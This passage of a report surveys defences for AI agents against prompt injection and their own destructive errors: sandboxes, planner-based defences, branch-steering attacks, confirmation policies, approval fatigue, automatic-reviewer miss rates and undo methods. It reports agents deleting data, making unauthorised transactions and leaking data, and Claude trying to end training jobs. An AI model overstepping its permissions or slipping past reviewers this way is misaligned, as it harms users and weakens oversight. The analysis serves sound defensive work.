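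Users can turn off the sandbox. OpenAI defines "full access" as running without the sandbox or any requests for approval, and most of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened under this setting. OpenAI is more cautious with its own agents. The configuration it published for running Codex safely does not permit full access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The agents read web pages from OpenAI's stored copies, so requesting a page should not send data to the page's owner, although the copy could still contain an injection.

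OpenAI describes these controls but doesn't measure how much damage they prevent. A design argument is more convincing here than for Chrome's critic, because an operating system blocks a forbidden write regardless of the model's reasoning. It is still unknown how often users switch the sandbox off or approve exceptions. Even a perfect sandbox would let the agent delete unsaved work inside the workspace.

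### When the next step depends on the page

A fixed plan suits a task such as paying a named bill, where the agent can tell from the request that it must read a file and then send money. Many tasks are less predictable. If a user asks the agent to buy a light bulb, the shop may require a one-time password at checkout, so the agent has to open the user's mailbox. A user may also ask the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email.

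Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six tasks of this kind among AgentDojo's 97. Their benchmark has 60, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 injection cases. Every task includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

CaMeL was tested along with three other defences that restrict the agent's tools. Tool Filter chooses the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works. DRIFT makes a plan, but a second check can approve departures from it.

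| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, so its perfect security score is meaningless. DRIFT kept more than half of the agent's usefulness and stopped nearly all the attacks, probably because it can revise its plan.

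Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to its fixed program. That is probably the main cause, but the test set-up may have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. It also sorted the same 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open, and classed only 12 as leaving the actions themselves open. A planner that knew the shop might ask for a password could write a branch for that case. Agents in AgentDyn were also told to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed one way around an overly strict limit.

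The attacks in AgentDyn are weak against newer models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. With no added defence, GPT-5-mini completed 64.8% of the attacked tasks and followed 0.4% of the standard injections. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of these defences than about whether a current model needs them.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots. Its planner anticipates what might happen by writing a program with branches for situations such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each of the agent's programs never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

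More branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The program already had a branch for closing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In this kind of attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker chooses which of the plan's existing steps will run, without adding any. Policies against it are hard to write because the same click can close a banner or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that trusted planning alone does not prevent such attacks.

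### Harm within the agent's permissions

Any limit on what an agent can reach has to allow whatever the user might legitimately want, and an attacker can use anything the limit allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Narrower permissions reduce the problem, but even a narrow permission allows both good and bad uses of the same action.

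In the task of sending Bob a document, an attacker could leave Bob's address unchanged but replace the document's name with that of another file he is allowed to read. CaMeL would then send the wrong file, because the planner's program would run as written, the recipient would be trusted, and the file's labels would permit Bob to read it. A stricter policy could reject any document name from an untrusted source, but it would also reject the correct name, which comes from the same notes.

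An attacker can also change a message's content without changing who receives it. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary, which FIDES then sends to the correct person. When they reviewed AgentDojo's results by hand, they excluded attacks that had only altered text, along with some Slack messages that the policies allowed. The zeros for FIDES and the basic agent with policies on therefore mean only that no attack broke the policies.

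Chrome's site limits have the same weakness. A shopping agent must be able to read reviews and buy things on the same site, so an injection can influence what it buys without access to any other site. The most successful kind of injection in StakeBench works this way, by pushing the agent towards a product like the one the user wants.

Deletion becomes a permitted action when the user asks for it. If the user wants promotional emails removed, CaMeL's planner has to write a program that deletes whatever the quarantined model classifies as promotional. A planted email could mislead that model into classifying other messages it reads at the same time as promotional, including ones the user wants to keep. The model could also make this mistake without any attacker. In both cases, the program would delete the wanted messages, and a policy that permits the clean-up would allow it.

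## Confirmation, overwrite training and undo

Limits on an agent's access will not stop it from deleting the wrong emails if the user has given it permission to delete emails. The user might stop it if the agent first shows the list and asks for confirmation. If the agent still deletes the wrong emails, the user can recover them from a copy the agent cannot reach. These defences target the damaging action itself, so they can work whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused it.

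### How a confirmation policy works

A confirmation policy is the part of an agent's written instructions that specifies when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI gives making purchases and sending certain communications as examples of actions that need confirmation. Before making a tool call that the policy covers, the model ends its turn with a question describing the action. The user's answer enters the conversation as an ordinary message, and the model should make the call only if the answer is yes.

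OpenAI trains its models to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a policy that developers can adapt to their applications. Because the rules are text in the prompt, OpenAI can change them quickly without retraining the model. It revised the policy for dots, its always-on agents, after testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then retested some of the scenarios, and the new policy helped in those, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

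A rule in the system message also outranks anything the agent reads while it works. The email in Anthropic's mailbox test claimed that no further confirmation was necessary, but a tool result has no authority to waive the rule. However, the model has to apply the rule itself, and an injection that redirects the model might also lead it to skip asking for confirmation.

OpenAI tests how reliably its models ask for confirmation when they operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If these scores are the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, Sol failed to ask in about one in 50 financial transactions and about one in 14 cases in general. The risk accumulates over a long task. An agent that should ask ten times, with an independent 7% chance of failing each time, would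 fail at least once in about 52% of tasks (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

The models have not become more reliable at this. The seven models OpenAI lists, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family, score 0.98 to 1.00 for transactions and communication, and 0.91 to 0.94 in general. Sol scores no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI does not publish how often the models ask unnecessarily, and an agent that asked before every click might get a perfect score.

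### The effect in simulated office work

OpenAI also ran its simulated office tasks, which it designed to invite mistakes, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
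| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but reduced GPT-6 Astra's by only about an eighth. Astra had less room to improve, probably because OpenAI had already trained it to be careful with consequential actions. Astra without the policy still did better than Sol with it, so switching from Sol to Astra would have prevented more damage than adding the policy to Sol.

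The rate of service disruption rose slightly for both models, as did Astra's rate of data exfiltration. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, but they are not evidence that the policy helps with either problem.

For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, but data exfiltration and unauthorised communication by only a little over a third. A purchase usually has an obvious point to stop and ask, such as the payment button. An agent can leak data without realising it, for example by saving a file in a folder that outsiders can open, and in that case it will not ask first.

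The fall in destructive actions is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate dropped to 0.0% for all three GPT-5.6 models, from 2.9% for Sol and 2.4% for Terra and Luna. Those percentages fit five, four and four failures in 170 runs each, the smallest number of runs consistent with the rounding. If the policy made no difference, the chance of all 13 failures occurring in the runs without it would be 1 in 2¹³, or about 1 in 8,000, assuming independent runs. With more runs at the same rates, that chance would be even smaller.

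OpenAI does not describe what happens in these tests after an agent asks for confirmation. If a run counts as safe once the agent stops to ask, the 0.0% means the agents did not destroy data without asking. It doesn't show that a real user would have refused.

With the policy, Sol still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases, although its score of 0.98 suggests that it fails to ask only about 2% of the time. The office tasks are probably harder because their instructions are ambiguous, so the agent may wrongly conclude that the user has already approved a purchase.

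OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, reports that additional confirmation and automated review further improved both models' results on an internal safety benchmark, but gives no figures. The table does not cover the newer models OpenAI has since released, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes.

### Approval fatigue

A confirmation request prevents damage only if the person reads it. People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

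The best figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

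To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

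The rejection rate for the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain only part of the drop, since testers who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The overall rate could also be lower than in real work, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer it compared with the testers, so it benefits from a result that makes human review look poor. Even so, the study gives little reason to rely on people who have to approve commands all day.

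Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are presumably about the plan's quality and not its safety. Still, a person cleaning up a mailbox would probably pay more attention to one list of everything the agent intends to delete than to a separate prompt for each message.

Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Most of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions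 happened with Codex's protections off.

### Miss and false-alarm rates for automatic review

Both companies now offer a second model that reviews commands in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, this made Codex stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. The reviewing models miss some dangerous commands.

| Reviewer tested by | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
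|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of overstepping by Claude | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic injections, without deletion or tampering | 0.7% |
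| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic injections, with deletion and tampering | 9.8% |

The test sets differ too much to show which company's reviewer is better. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent's own mistakes because it comes from real work. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Adding deletions and data tampering to OpenAI's injection test raised the reviewer's miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%, so it must have missed more than 9.8% of the added actions. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed these actions mostly because it rated them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

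False alarms were rare. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless tool calls made by agents used by the company's employees. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of actions that users had approved, but some of those refusals may have been correct, since users approve nearly everything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose between the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

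Anthropic made automatic review the default for Claude Code on several plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Training a model not to overwrite the user's work

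An agent does not need to ask for confirmation before overwriting other people's work if it leaves that work alone. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.3-Codex to do this. While the agent worked on a task, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the agent if it did not revert them during the run.

For example, an agent might be renaming a function throughout a project when the simulated user rewrites one of the affected lines. The agent would lose the reward if it restored its own version, but not if it left the new line and fitted the rest of its work around it. An agent that stopped working would also leave the edit alone, so OpenAI presumably rewarded finishing the task as well, but its description mentions only the reward for not reverting edits.

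GPT-5.3-Codex overwrote the user's work about half as often as its predecessor, but OpenAI had added a prompt about conflicting edits as well as the overwrite training. OpenAI doesn't report results for the training alone, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The reward may also explain why GPT-5.3-Codex did so badly when it had to undo its own changes and keep the user's. That task requires an agent to tell its own edits from someone else's, but an agent can earn the reward without learning to do this, by never reverting anything.

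A model trained to avoid overwriting the user's material should keep that habit in every application, whereas the cautious prompts that OpenAI relied on before GPT-5.6 work only in products that include them. But training does not block overwrites, and Sol still sometimes overwrote the user's material in OpenAI's test.

### Undo

Undo works after the damage is done, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous action in advance. It can reverse a deletion whether it was caused by prompt injection, made by mistake or approved by a tired user. The main methods are much older than AI agents.

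A snapshot records the state of a disk, folder or database at one moment. Many systems keep the existing blocks of data and write later changes elsewhere instead of copying everything, so a snapshot takes little time and, at first, little space. An application could make one before each agent task, but restoring a whole snapshot also discards legitimate changes made since. If the application takes a snapshot of a folder at 2:00, a colleague edits a budget in it at 2:10 and the agent deletes the folder at 2:20, restoring the snapshot recovers the folder without the colleague's edit.

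Versioned storage would also recover the edit, because it keeps the earlier version whenever a file changes. It hides deleted files and keeps their old versions. Many online document editors and cloud storage services can work this way. Git also keeps old versions, but only of work that someone has committed (recorded as a version). Anthropic lets Claude Code in auto mode edit files inside a project without checking each edit, and notes that users can review those edits through version control. Version control would not have helped with the uncommitted work that Sol may have destroyed on the wrong virtual machine.

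With delayed deletion, a service hides an item immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, as many mail services do with their trash folders. The method fails if nobody notices the loss before the period ends. It also fails if the agent can empty the trash, so the service should require separate permission for permanent deletion.

A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent cannot delete or change the backup. A company can keep backups in an account for which the agent has no credentials, or in storage that blocks deletion until a set date. A folder synchronised between several computers is not a backup, because deleting a file on one computer also deletes it on the others.

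Backups limit the damage but rarely eliminate it. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random time destroys on average 12 hours of work. The business may also be unable to operate normally while the data is being restored. PocketOS, for example, had to work from an old backup while it waited to hear whether its hosting company could recover the database.

The results of OpenAI's clean-up test suggest that asking the agent to reverse its own changes is a poor substitute for any of these methods. Software that keeps the old data can restore it without relying on the model's record of what it changed.

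OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often their models take destructive actions in tests, but not how much of the lost data a user could recover. A tester could measure this by running the same tasks on storage that keeps snapshots or earlier versions, then recording what share of the data was recovered and how long it took. Without such results, the argument for undo with agents relies on how storage systems work and on their long use in recovering from human error.

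### What undo cannot restore

Undo cannot reverse disclosure. If an agent sends a client list to the wrong person, restoring the sender's files does not remove the recipient's copy. A company can replace a leaked password, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked confidential document. In its study of flagged sessions, Anthropic rated harm on a scale from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

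Whether a payment can be refunded depends on the seller or the bank, and a criminal who has received cryptocurrency is unlikely to return it. Someone may act on a message before the sender corrects it. Stopping a running program can also destroy work that hasn't been saved to disk. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have ended training runs on hundreds of graphics processors. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Had they run, a disk backup would have restored only the progress those jobs had already saved.

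With a confirmation policy, Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's office tests, but it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases and disclosed data in 4.5%. Undo would have done little about these two kinds of failure, which were Astra's most common.

Where undo works, it can make confirmation more effective. If a user can easily restore a moved file or an edited paragraph, the agent can make those changes without asking and request confirmation only for payments, external messages and permanent deletions. The user is more likely to read each request when there are fewer of them.

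A delay can also give people time to cancel some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. Some mail services hold each outgoing message for several seconds so the sender can cancel it. A company could hold an agent's messages to outsiders for an hour, or have the agent leave them as drafts. Someone would then have to check them before they went out, and a long queue could bring back approval fatigue.
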